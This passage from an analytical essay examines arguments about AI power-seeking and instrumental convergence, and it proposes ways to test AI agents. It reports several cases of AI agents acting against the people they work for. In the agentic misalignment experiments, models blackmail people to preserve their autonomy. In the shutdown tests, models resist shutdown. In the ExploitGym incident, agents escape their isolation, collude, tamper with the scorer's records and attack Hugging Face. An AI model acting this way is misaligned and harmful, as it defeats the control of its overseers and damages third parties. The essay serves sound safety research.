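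The remaining bias favors choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, the same reasoning gives a probability of 9/10 that she waits. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that choose a whole plan and stick to it and in agents that predict what they will want at each later step.

Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, better cognition, new technology or more resources. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving her cognition, because she can't predict what she would do afterwards. In the comments on the draft, Gallow says that new technology could make more plans available but their results less predictable, and that it is hard to tell which bias would be stronger.

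A bias towards having more choices can make an agent less likely to survive. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If she chooses a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because many plans begin with playing and only one begins with the safe option.

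This result depends on Sia caring about how often she plays as well as whether she lives. If she cared only about living or only about dying, the number of plans would make no difference. An agent that wanted to live would take the safe option. In a comment on the draft, a reader objects more generally that similar histories should have similar values, so Gallow's independence assumption is unrealistic. This is a good objection, and it applies to any argument that counts outcomes as if an agent's attitudes to them were unrelated.

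Gallow also stresses that one option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Tarsney, by contrast, argues that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. Both points are reasonable, because a weak bias is poor evidence that an agent will do something but may still justify a precaution if the harm would be severe.

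### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that we could reverse the prediction about shutdown by replacing the single "off" state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem about keeping options open then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

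Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, we could easily remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. If they instead say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, then we can no longer predict what the agent will do from the number of states, as the argument about shutdown requires.

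The best reply is to accept that the agent would regard the dream states as much the same, but to keep counting outcomes separately when they differ in ways that might be relevant to its goal. Suppose Dreamland contains 1,000 states and there are ten very different outcomes outside it. If we draw a separate utility for every state, the agent prefers Dreamland with probability 1,000/1,010, or about 99 per cent. If the agent values all the dream states identically, Dreamland counts as one outcome, and the probability falls to 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

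On this reply, most agents avoid shutdown if staying on gives them access to many outcomes that matter to them and being off does not. That condition plausibly holds for an agent that has a goal about the outside world and can affect that world only while running, but it doesn't hold for every agent. The coffee robot could be off with coffee on the desk or off without it, and the difference between those outcomes matters more to it than anything else it could do that day. A model with a single "off" state would not represent that difference.

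The reply therefore saves the method but weakens the conclusion. The theorem is still mathematically correct, but to apply it we have to know something about which differences the agent is likely to care about, and we can't get that information from a map of the environment.

### Permuted goals and the actual agent

Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so facts about permuted values don't affect what it does. For example, an agent might value being shut down at 3, two states on the left at 2 each, two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent will shut itself down, even though most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown. If we swapped the 3 with one of the 1s, for instance, it would go right.

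The permutations would still be relevant if the agent could easily have ended up with different values. Thorstad doubts that an intelligent agent with reasonably good training could have. His analogy is a choice between helping an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. It isn't plausible that he could easily have had the reverse values. If we add blackmail and murder as options, helping her is best in only 6 of the 24 permutations of his values, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

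Permutations represent what an observer doesn't know, so a defender of the method can agree that they have no influence on the agent. An observer who knew that the agent valued shutdown most would predict that it will shut down, while one who knew nothing would have no reason to favour one permutation over another. Most observers are somewhere in between, because they know how the designers trained the agent but not exactly what it learned.

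We can combine the two kinds of information. Suppose an observer is 95 per cent confident that training has given an agent a goal that favours accepting shutdown. For the remaining 5 per cent, the observer treats the goal as a random draw, with ten distinct outcomes available if the agent stays on and one if it shuts down. The probability that the agent prefers to stay on is then 0.05 × 10/11, or about 4.5 per cent. Without information about training, it would be 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

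Turner and colleagues allow for this adjustment. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward seeking power in harmful ways. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are close to random.

The calculation also shows that part of Thorstad's objection still holds, because nearly all of the reduction comes from the observer's confidence in the training, and the theorem gives no grounds for that confidence. Even when training goes wrong, the resulting goal may be closer to the intended one than to a random one, in which case 10/11 is the wrong figure for the remaining 5 per cent.

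The objection doesn't apply to Tarsney's result about absolute convergence, because that result doesn't depend on permutations. If an upgrade extends an agent's set of lotteries in every direction, it is better for that agent given its actual values, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Real options like this are hard to find. Tarsney concedes that most choices involve trade-offs, because each one closes off possibilities that another would have left open.

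## Predicting choices when a harmful means is useful but avoidable

An agent may pass up a useful means because it dislikes what using that means would involve. Thorstad therefore splits Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence into the claim that certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve, and the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

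It also matters how much of something an agent will pursue. Thorstad hopes for a monthly salary, but few people would rob a bank for more money, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Showing that AI agents would seek some power is therefore much easier than showing that they would seek enough to disempower humanity. To predict whether an agent will pursue a useful means, we need to know what else it could do and how it chooses.

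### Two plans and four robots

Suppose the coffee robot arrives at a crowded café. It has a 0.95 chance of getting the coffee to the desk by ten if it pushes to the front, knocking people over, and a 0.90 chance if it queues. Success is worth 100 and failure nothing, and a robot that weighs the harm assigns it a disutility of 10. Now suppose the queue is too long for waiting to work, so pushing is the only plan left. The table compares four robots with different decision rules.

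| Robot | How it chooses | If queuing can work | If queuing can't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | Takes the plan most likely to succeed | Pushes (0.95 against 0.90) | Pushes (0.95 against 0) |
| Cost-weigher | Subtracts the harm from the expected value | Queues (90 against 85) | Pushes (85 against 0) |
| Threshold robot | Accepts any plan with a chance above 0.85, and prefers a clean one | Queues | Pushes |
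| Abstainer | Never takes a harmful plan | Queues | Gives up on the coffee |

When queuing can work, pushing is merely useful, and only the maximiser pushes. When queuing can't work, pushing is necessary, so the cost-weigher and the threshold robot push too, while the abstainer gives up its goal. The maximiser pushes in both cases, so to predict its choice we only need to know which plan is more likely to succeed. To predict what the other three will do, we need to know whether pushing is necessary.

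The cost-weigher's behaviour depends on the disutility it assigns to the harm. When queuing can work, pushing adds 0.05 to its chance of success, so it pushes only if that disutility is below 5. When the queue is too long for queuing to work, it pushes if the disutility is below 95. A cost-weigher that assigned the harm a disutility of 3 would behave like the maximiser here, and one that assigned it 100 would behave like the abstainer. Only a cost-weigher with a disutility between 5 and 95 would change its choice depending on whether queuing can work.

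An avoidable harm can also be worth doing if the alternative is poor enough. With the original disutility of 10, the cost-weigher pushes once queuing's chance of success falls below 85 per cent. The threshold robot switches at about the same point, but we can tell the two apart by changing both plans' chances of success. If pushing succeeded 99 per cent of the time and queuing 87 per cent, the cost-weigher would push, because 99 minus 10 is 89, which is more than 87. The threshold robot would still queue.

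Thorstad describes two kinds of severe misalignment. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent gives far too little disvalue to some kinds of human disempowerment. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the disempowerment. Corresponding changes to the cost-weigher's numbers would make it push through the crowd. It would push if it gave the harm a disutility of 3, or if it kept the disutility at 10 but valued the coffee at 300, since pushing would then be worth 285 − 10 = 275 and queuing 270.

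Thorstad doubts that training will produce agents with such extreme values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. They compare such a system to a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy its competitors, because it gives at least a modest weight to the welfare of people in other countries. Such restraint is plausible when the state could do almost as well by trading with those countries. But a modest weight may not be enough if conquest is the only way to get what it wants, just as a disutility of 10 stops the cost-weigher only while queuing is a good alternative.

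Thorstad says that the argument from shutdown avoidance would support the catastrophic conclusion if agents saw disempowering humanity as a *necessary* strategy for preventing shutdown. The example of the four robots suggests that necessity is neither enough nor required. An abstainer would accept being shut down even if disempowering humanity were the only way to prevent it. A maximiser would disempower humanity to slightly improve its chances of staying on, even if it could probably stay on without doing so.

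### The price of a clean plan

Some writers have tried to predict harm without assuming anything about how an AI system chooses. Zack Davis, for example, said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans, not about AI psychology. In 2023, Rob Bensinger gave a more detailed version. He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, and knowing only that it would achieve something like whole-brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain on a computer). He expected that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

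Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorem about keeping options open, disagrees in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "psychology" for anything that affects how a system computes its next action, including its goals and how it searches for plans. In his example, someone with only a few minutes stands in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The doors prevent him from eating both, whatever he wants, but don't determine which fruit he will choose.

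The *alignment tax*, the disadvantage of insisting on a safe plan, is also a fact about the world. Turner measures it by how much less likely an agent is to succeed if it considers only safe plans. For the coffee robot, the tax is 0.05 if queuing can work and 0.95 if it can't. Whether the robot will accept this lower chance of success depends on how it chooses.

At one extreme, the tax is zero because a safe plan works as well as any other, so an agent that still does harm does so entirely because of its psychology. At the other extreme, no safe plan can succeed, so any agent that tries to succeed is dangerous. Turner's example is torturing everyone for ever, and he notes that neither Davis nor Bensinger claims that ordinary ambitious tasks are like this. Between these extremes, the world determines how large the tax is, and whether an agent accepts it to avoid doing harm depends on the agent's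 psychology.

Turner also separates two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most *goals* give agents a reason to take similar actions. The other claim, which he calls success-conditioned convergence, is that most *plans* that would achieve a difficult goal are dangerous. Even if most of these plans are dangerous, the agent might not choose a dangerous one.

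Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve some goal, and 990 of them are harmful. A plan drawn at random will be harmful 99 per cent of the time. An abstainer that can recognise all the clean plans will choose one of those ten. A maximiser will choose the plan most likely to succeed, which will also be harmful 99 per cent of the time if harmful and clean plans are equally good on average. Drawing at random, with or without a weighting for length, is another assumption about how the agent selects its plan.

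Turner accepts that a weaker claim might be true, namely that training an AI system hard for success by default produces one that selects dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. That claim is partly about the system's psychology, so evidence about how training shapes its choices would count for or against the claim.

### Why most plans may still matter

A commenter on the essay replied that a claim about most successful programs could still be a good first explanation of why a particular AI system would do harm. The commenter compared this to explaining how gas behaves in two containers with a sliding door between them. Someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55 per cent of the particles on one side, and the simplest explanation is that very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. That is still a good explanation even though,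 in principle, a device could track every particle and open and close the door fast enough to trap more of them on one side.

The commenter claimed only that Turner needed more than the possibility of a system that favours safe plans, not that AI systems are like the gas. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the space of programs instead of the way we select from it. The commenter partly agreed, but thought it could be fair to blame the space of programs if we assume some simple way of drawing from it.

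The comparison to closing a door works less well the more strongly an agent selects for plans that avoid harm. Someone closing a door doesn't influence which particles are on which side, but an agent that minds harm can reject a harmful plan and look for another. Turner notes that an honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might do this.

An agent with an imperfect filter may still choose a harmful plan most of the time. Suppose it draws from the 1,000 plans at random and carries out the first one that passes its filter, which accepts every clean plan and rejects 95 per cent of the harmful ones. On average, about 50 harmful plans and 10 clean ones would pass, so the agent carries out a harmful plan about 83 per cent of the time. To reduce this to 10 per cent, the filter would have to miss no more than about one harmful plan in 900.

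This supports the commenter, because the share of harmful plans can largely determine the result even when the agent is trying to avoid harm. But it assumes that the agent draws complete plans at random. An agent that builds its plans from steps it knows to be harmless may never consider most of the other 990. We can't tell by counting plans which description fits better.

Searching for a clean plan can also be part of the tax. Suppose an abstainer has a perfect filter but only enough time to examine 50 plans. If each plan has a 1 per cent chance of being clean, the abstainer finds a clean one only about 39 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). Otherwise it has to give up, even though ten clean plans exist.

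### What we can infer from success

We can make one kind of inference without knowing how an agent chooses. If the agent succeeded and a means was necessary, then the means was in place. For example, if a courier made her delivery while the ferry wasn't running, we can infer that she crossed the bridge, even if we don't know whether she dislikes bridges.

The agent may not have supplied the means. If the clinic can't receive the parcel unless the gate is open, a successful delivery shows that the gate was open. It doesn't show that the courier phoned the porter to open it, because the porter might have forgotten to lock it.

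We learn much less about a means that was only useful. Suppose the coffee robot is equally likely to be any of the four in the table. If queuing can work, one robot in four pushes. Learning that the coffee arrived raises the probability that the robot pushed only from 25 to 26 per cent:

0.95 / (0.95 + 3 × 0.90) ≈ 0.26

If queuing can't work, the probability that the robot pushes is 75 per cent before we know the result and 100 per cent once we know that it succeeded, because the abstainer can't have succeeded.

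If an agent's decision to take a means is independent of everything else that affects success, then success multiplies the odds that the agent took it by p₁/p₀, where p₁ is the chance of success with the means and p₀ the chance without it. For pushing, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. For charging the courier's van, it is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. If she charges on half of all mornings, a successful delivery raises the probability that she charged from 50 to 60 per cent, and if she charges on a tenth of them, from 10 to 14 per cent.

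We therefore need a starting probability, which depends on how the agent chooses. As p₀ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the starting probability matters less. If the means is strictly necessary, the starting probability doesn't matter at all, as long as the agent had some chance of succeeding.

The same is true of whole-brain emulation. If every plan that achieved it were harmful, success would imply that the harm had occurred, whatever the AI system's psychology. But if even one plan in a hundred were harmless, we would have to ask how the system found its plan. In neither case could we infer that the system would try, because it may prefer to give up the goal.

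### Weighing power against the alternatives

To predict whether an agent will try to gain power, we have to compare the attempt with the agent's best alternative. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out a framework for making this comparison for an AI system that might "go rogue", meaning seek or keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended.

The comparison only makes sense for a system whose behaviour results from planning, that sticks to its plans, and that considers a rogue plan at all. The system must also give at least some weight to what happens in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. If a system has ten minutes to finish a coding task, hacking into more computers might help in principle but take too long.

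For a system that meets these conditions, Carlsmith compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. The result depends on the chance that the rogue option would succeed and on four other things:

- *satisfaction* (S): how much the agent values its best alternative;
- *ambition* (A): how much it values the power it would get if it succeeded;
- *inhibition* (I): how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power;
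- *failure aversion* (F): how much it dislikes trying and failing.

If we measure all four on the same scale and call the chance of success p, then going rogue is the better option when:

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

This formula applies to pushing through the café. The cost-weigher's ambition is 100 and its inhibition is 10. Its failure aversion is also 10, because it knocks people over even if it never gets the coffee. The left-hand side is 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 10 = 85, which is less than its satisfaction of 90 from queuing.

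Carlsmith's example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Success would mean lying, stealing and going on the run, and failure could mean prison. Suppose her ambition is 100, her inhibition 20 and her failure aversion 40. Trying to steal the money is then worth 0.5 × (100 − 20) − 0.5 × 40 = 20 to her. If keeping her job is worth 30, she won't try, even though the money would be extremely useful.

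If the job were worth only 10 to her, she would attempt the theft. Her employer could still prevent it by improving security enough to cut her chance of success to 0.4, which would make the attempt worth 8. A stronger aversion to stealing would work too, since an inhibition of 50 would reduce the value of the attempt to 5. Carlsmith calls the first approach *option control* and the second *motivation control*. He argues that work on AI safety has concentrated too much on extreme versions of each, whereas societies prevent crime by combining the two, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong.

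A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, was more pessimistic about satisfaction, expecting almost no overlap between such AI systems' values and ours. The commenter therefore guessed that their best harmless alternative would be worth close to zero to them. In the employee's case, if satisfaction falls from 30 to zero, stealing becomes worthwhile at a 33 per cent chance of success instead of 58 per cent.

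An agent that gets nothing from behaving well is in the same position as the robot whose queue is too long. It may have many harmless options, but none of them helps it achieve its end. How likely this is depends on what the agent wants. A robot that wants coffee gets most of what it wants by queuing. The commenter's guess is more plausible for a system that has acquired an end its owners would never knowingly help it achieve.

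### When power is easy to get

Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for expecting AI systems to seek power relies on an extreme case, in which a superintelligent system could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Failure aversion then hardly matters, because the system is almost certain to succeed. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can probably find a path that doesn't conflict with them. It will take over if it values having taken over even slightly more than its best alternative. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, though not inevitable, that the first superintelligent agent will be in this position, especially if AI capabilities increase very quickly.

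This fits Tarsney's conclusion that convergence is most useful for predicting agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. For weaker agents, we have to examine their options and motivations in detail. An agent that doesn't try to seize power when the attempt is risky might do so when success is almost certain. With her original satisfaction of 30, the employee would steal the money if she were sure to get away with it, because the theft would then be worth 80 to her.

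The claim that inhibitions matter less when there are many paths to power depends on how independently those paths conflict with the inhibitions. Suppose each path has a 90 per cent chance of conflicting with one of the agent's inhibitions. A single path then has a 10 per cent chance of being acceptable to the agent. If there are 20 paths and the conflicts are independent, the chance that at least one is acceptable is about 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

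An agent's objections to different paths to power may be roughly independent if it objects only to particular methods. An agent that refuses to lie can look for an honest way to take over, and one that refuses to break into computers can try persuasion. But an agent that objects to ruling over people has the same objection to every path. In Carlsmith's terms, that objection raises the agent's inhibition and lowers its ambition, because the agent dislikes both the steps to power and the result. Adding more paths doesn't change what such an agent does, however easy those paths are.

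## Checking predictions against observed agents

We have to watch an AI agent in more than one situation to find out which of the four café robots it resembles. We learn little from a single harmful act, because three of the four robots push when queuing can't work.

### What a test has to vary

Suppose a harmful means gives an agent a 0.95 chance of reaching its end. The tester can vary the agent's best chance without it:

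| Best chance without the harmful means | What a harmful choice would suggest |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent prefers the harm to giving up the end |
| 0.60 | It accepts the harm for a large gain |
| 0.90 | It accepts the harm for a small gain |
| 0.98 | It has some reason other than usefulness, or has made a mistake |

The harmful means is necessary only in the first row. The last row is a control, because the harmless route is better there. An agent that does harm as often in the last row as in the first isn't responding to how useful the harm is.

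The tester should also repeat each row with milder and more serious harms, to tell a cost-weigher from a maximiser.

Opening a harmless route can change an agent's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the route. For example, telling an agent that it may appeal to a manager also hints that somebody is paying attention. To control for this, the tester can mention the manager in both versions of the test and say in one of them that she can't be reached. The tester should also check that the agent noticed the route, since it can't choose an option it doesn't know about.

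Language models can respond differently to the same situation, so each version of a test needs many runs. If an agent does harm in 80 of 100 runs when harm is the only route, and in 10 of 100 when another route is open, the difference is 70 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. If it does no harm in 100 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, because an agent with that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of producing 100 harmless runs (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on its safety tests of that model, cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

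*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) systematically varies 12 features of the environment, six strategic and six not, and measures how they affect the rate at which language models take unauthorised actions. If an agent's behaviour depends mainly on what it stands to gain, the strategic features should matter most. If the other features matter just as much, habit or sensitivity to wording becomes a better explanation.

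They also guard against circular analysis. A researcher who tries many scenarios, keeps the one with the most alarming result and reports the rate from those same runs will overstate how common the behaviour is. *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions the related criticism that researchers in earlier work found the worrying behaviour by searching for it.

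### Securing the sub-goal in advance

Changing the available routes shows how an agent responds to necessity, but not what the agent wanted from a particular step. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing this by guaranteeing the step's outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent still acts to bring it about.

In their informal definition, an agent that takes action *a* intended to cause outcome *o* if another action *a′* would be just as good for the agent were it also guaranteed to cause *o*. One of their examples is Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to set the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still want to set the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy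 it.

For the courier, charging first has an expected utility of 90 and leaving at once has 80. If a colleague has already charged the van, leaving at once has an expected utility of 0.95 × 100 = 95. That is at least as good as 90, so by the definition, a charged van was what she wanted from charging.

The formal condition for intending a set of outcomes Y by following policy π is that, for some alternative policy π̂:

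expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π̂ with Y fixed as π would have left it

Y must also be minimal, so no smaller set can satisfy the condition. This handles actions with several motives. Ward and colleagues imagine Alice donating to charity to help people, impress her friends and get a tax deduction, none of which would be enough to persuade her alone. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the condition holds without it.

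An observer usually can't calculate an AI system's expected utility, so the paper also gives a behavioural version, in which the system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when that outcome is guaranteed. The two versions agree if the system would choose optimally whenever an outcome is guaranteed, and changes its behaviour only when doing so is strictly better. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately.

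One of their applications is to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't its reason for running right. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. On the original levels, both agents would have run right and collected the coin.

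Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it the goal of making a user say "banana". It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana straight away, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. In another exchange, they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then tried to get the user to say "monkey" first, which the instructions had made a necessary means.

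These are single exchanges, and another one shows how the test can mislead. A user asked GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Because GPT-4 stopped translating once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a naive use of the test implies that it had translated the instructions to teach him. More plausibly, the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

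Even when the test works, it can't be used to tell whether a means is necessary or merely useful. The courier stops trying to charge the van if a colleague has already charged it, and she stops reaching for the parcel if a colleague has already handed it to her. The test gives the same result in both cases, although charging the van is merely useful and getting hold of the parcel is necessary.

Ward and colleagues describe a robot for which resisting shutdown is one of the "necessary steps" to fetching coffee. Their definition would count resisting shutdown as intended even if a second robot could have brought the coffee 80 per cent of the time.

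The test also doesn't separate a means from an end, because an agent may stop pursuing either once somebody has guaranteed it. To tell them apart, the tester can also guarantee the supposed end or open another route to it. The table shows what we expect from three agents that all pursue some outcome X, such as staying switched on.

| What the tester does | X is only a means | X is an end in itself | X is a habit |
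|---|---|---|---|
| Secures X in advance | Stops pursuing X | Stops, unless it wants more of X | Carries on |
| Secures the end that X was supposed to serve | Stops pursuing X | Carries on | Carries on |
| Opens an equally good, cheaper route without X | Switches to the new route | Carries on | Carries on |

The entries for habit assume that the tester's change doesn't happen to trigger a different habit, as it probably did in the translation case.

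### What a causal diagram can detect

Before running an agent, a designer may want to know which sub-goals it could have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses diagrams in which arrows show what influences what. One node represents the agent's decision, one or more represent its utility, and the rest represent features of the world. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* for a feature X if it can influence its utility by influencing X.

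Their example is a program that recommends posts and whose utility is the number of clicks. The choice of posts affects clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. It also affects the user's opinions, which affect later clicks. To isolate the second influence, we imagine the user seeing the usual post but holding the opinions that some other post would have produced. If the number of clicks changes, influencing opinions matters to the program's utility. An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), says more simply that the agent can benefit from controlling X, or would lose utility if it lost that control.

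The diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion applies to intention. The agent can't intend to cause X without such a path. If the path exists, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes causing X intentional, though the actual ones may give the agent no reason to cause X.

So a path shows that control over X might be useful, but not that X is necessary. The recommendation program could get many clicks from posts that don't change people's opinions. Even if every path from the decision to utility goes through X, the end may happen without X. Suppose the coffee robot can affect the coffee only by staying on. Every path from its decision to the coffee then goes through "robot on", but if it switches off, the second robot may bring the coffee anyway.

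The diagrams are most informative when a path is missing. If the agent can't affect a switch, or the switch can't affect anything the agent values, a designer can rule out controlling that switch as a sub-goal without knowing any of the probabilities.

### Inferring the end from landmarks

Landmarks can help an observer who doesn't know the agent's end. The observer lists some candidate ends, finds the landmarks for each, and watches which ones the agent reaches.

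Suppose the courier may be going to the clinic, to a school also across the river, or to a shop on the near bank. The observer initially considers the three equally likely. The table gives the probability of seeing each event if she completes the delivery.

| Event | Clinic | School | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks up a parcel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She crosses the river | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| She signs in with the clinic's porter | 1 | 0 | 0 |

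The observer learns nothing about her destination from seeing her pick up a parcel, because she would do that wherever she was going. Seeing her cross the river cuts the probability that she is going to the shop from 33 to about 2 per cent (0.05 / 2.05) and leaves the clinic and the school equally likely. If she then signs in with the porter, the observer knows which place she is going to.

If she completes her delivery without crossing the river, she can't have been going to the clinic or the school. Skipping a merely useful means is weaker evidence. If she charges the van on half of her trips to the clinic and none of her trips to the shop, leaving without charging makes the clinic less likely but doesn't rule it out.

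Convergent sub-goals are weak evidence of an agent's end. If nearly every end gives an agent a reason to acquire computing power, an observer learns almost nothing about its end by seeing it do so. To distinguish a harmless end from a dangerous one, the observer should look for steps that the dangerous end requires and the harmless one makes unlikely. There may be few such steps if the agent is very capable.

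### Agents facing an obstacle

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published experiments in which language models worked as autonomous agents in simulated companies. *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, explains that the models' goals conflicted with a change in the company's direction. Some models chose blackmail or corporate espionage to achieve their assigned goals or preserve their autonomy.

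*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces a description of the experiments for use in a survey. According to this description, models from every major provider in the study were at least somewhat willing to do such things when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. In extreme scenarios, this included actions that could have led to someone's death. In the blackmail scenarios, a model had the chance to prevent something that was about to happen to it. The researchers reportedly knew of no such case in real use.

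These scenarios belong near the top of the first table, where the agent is unlikely to succeed without the harmful means. The results are evidence against the claim that all these models are abstainers, but they don't distinguish a maximiser from a cost-weigher or a threshold robot. A more informative version would add a colleague who can reverse the company's decision and usually answers messages. A model that wrote to the colleague would be treating blackmail as a last resort, but it would be much more worrying if a model blackmailed anyway, because harmless alternatives are common in ordinary work.

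According to the description, the behaviour came from deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, so misread instructions are a less likely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the models recognised a test or were continuing a familiar kind of story. If a model discovers a damaging secret just before someone acts against it, blackmail is a fairly obvious next scene. The control from the first table would help separate the story explanation from one based on the models' goals. If models still used the secret when doing so would only make success less likely, the story would be the better explanation.

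*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether models resist shutdown. A model works through a series of questions, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, it learns that the next use of the command will run a script that shuts it down. The researchers count the model as resisting if it still answers later questions.

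Whether resistance was necessary depends on what we take the model's end to be. Avoiding the shutdown is necessary if the end is to answer every question and nobody else will answer the rest. But if the end is to do what the user wants, and the user wants the model to shut down, resisting works against that end. The same behaviour could therefore come from a model that values its own survival, one that is trying too hard to finish its work, or one that has misjudged which instruction takes priority.

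We could separate the first two by announcing the shutdown after the last question. A model whose only goal was to finish the questions would then have no reason to resist, just as the coffee robot has no reason to stay on once the coffee is on the desk. We could also tell the model before the shutdown that another model will answer the remaining questions equally well. To test for a misunderstanding, we could state plainly that the shutdown takes priority over the questions.

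*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the experiments suggest some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations. But it argues that most of the results for twelve of the models could well count as evidence *against* widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some systems sometimes resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The experiments can't support the stronger claim by themselves, because finishing a set of questions doesn't require a model to accept any serious harm. An agent that weighs the harm of resisting may resist shutdown when that harm is slight but accept it when the harm is severe.

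### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use one specified weakness to break into a target program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

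ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness. This was unintentional, but it left agents assigned those targets with no legitimate way to succeed. Within hours of setting up a shared message board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags directly. But they believed that the automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

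As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents anticipated in the scorer, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated.

| If the agents' end was | Other routes to it | The attack was |
|---|---|---|
| To exploit a target that was exploitable | Working on the target as instructed | Not necessary |
| To exploit a target that was not exploitable | None, with or without the attack | Useless |
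| To get a passing score | Submitting the generated flag | Not necessary |
| To get a passing score, given what the agents believed | Other ways of fooling the scorer | Useful at most |

The attack wasn't necessary for the assigned task in any of these rows. Even to the agents, it was only one project among several. The agents also tried to replace the target programs with easier ones and to alter the records they thought the scorer would read. These alternatives were also violations, so they don't show that the agents believed they had a harmless way to pass.

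The incident does contain something like the comparison that a good test would make, because some tasks had a legitimate solution and others did not. METR reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Suppose 35 per cent of agents had an impossible task, and 80 per cent of those that started cheating came from that group. An impossible task would then have made an agent about seven times as likely to start cheating:

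(0.80 / 0.35) / (0.20 / 0.65) ≈ 7.4

The 80 per cent is invented, but any figure well above 35 per cent would support the same conclusion. We would expect this from agents that cheat mainly when they can't succeed otherwise.

It doesn't explain why so many joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the board's research would be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

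Some agents risked failing their own tasks in experiments that could help the others. One recruiter argued that an agent whose record already contained an illegitimate flag had no score left to lose. That argument makes sense for an agent that cares at least a little about the others, since it would give up almost nothing by volunteering. But an agent that wanted only to pass its own task would have had no reason to volunteer.

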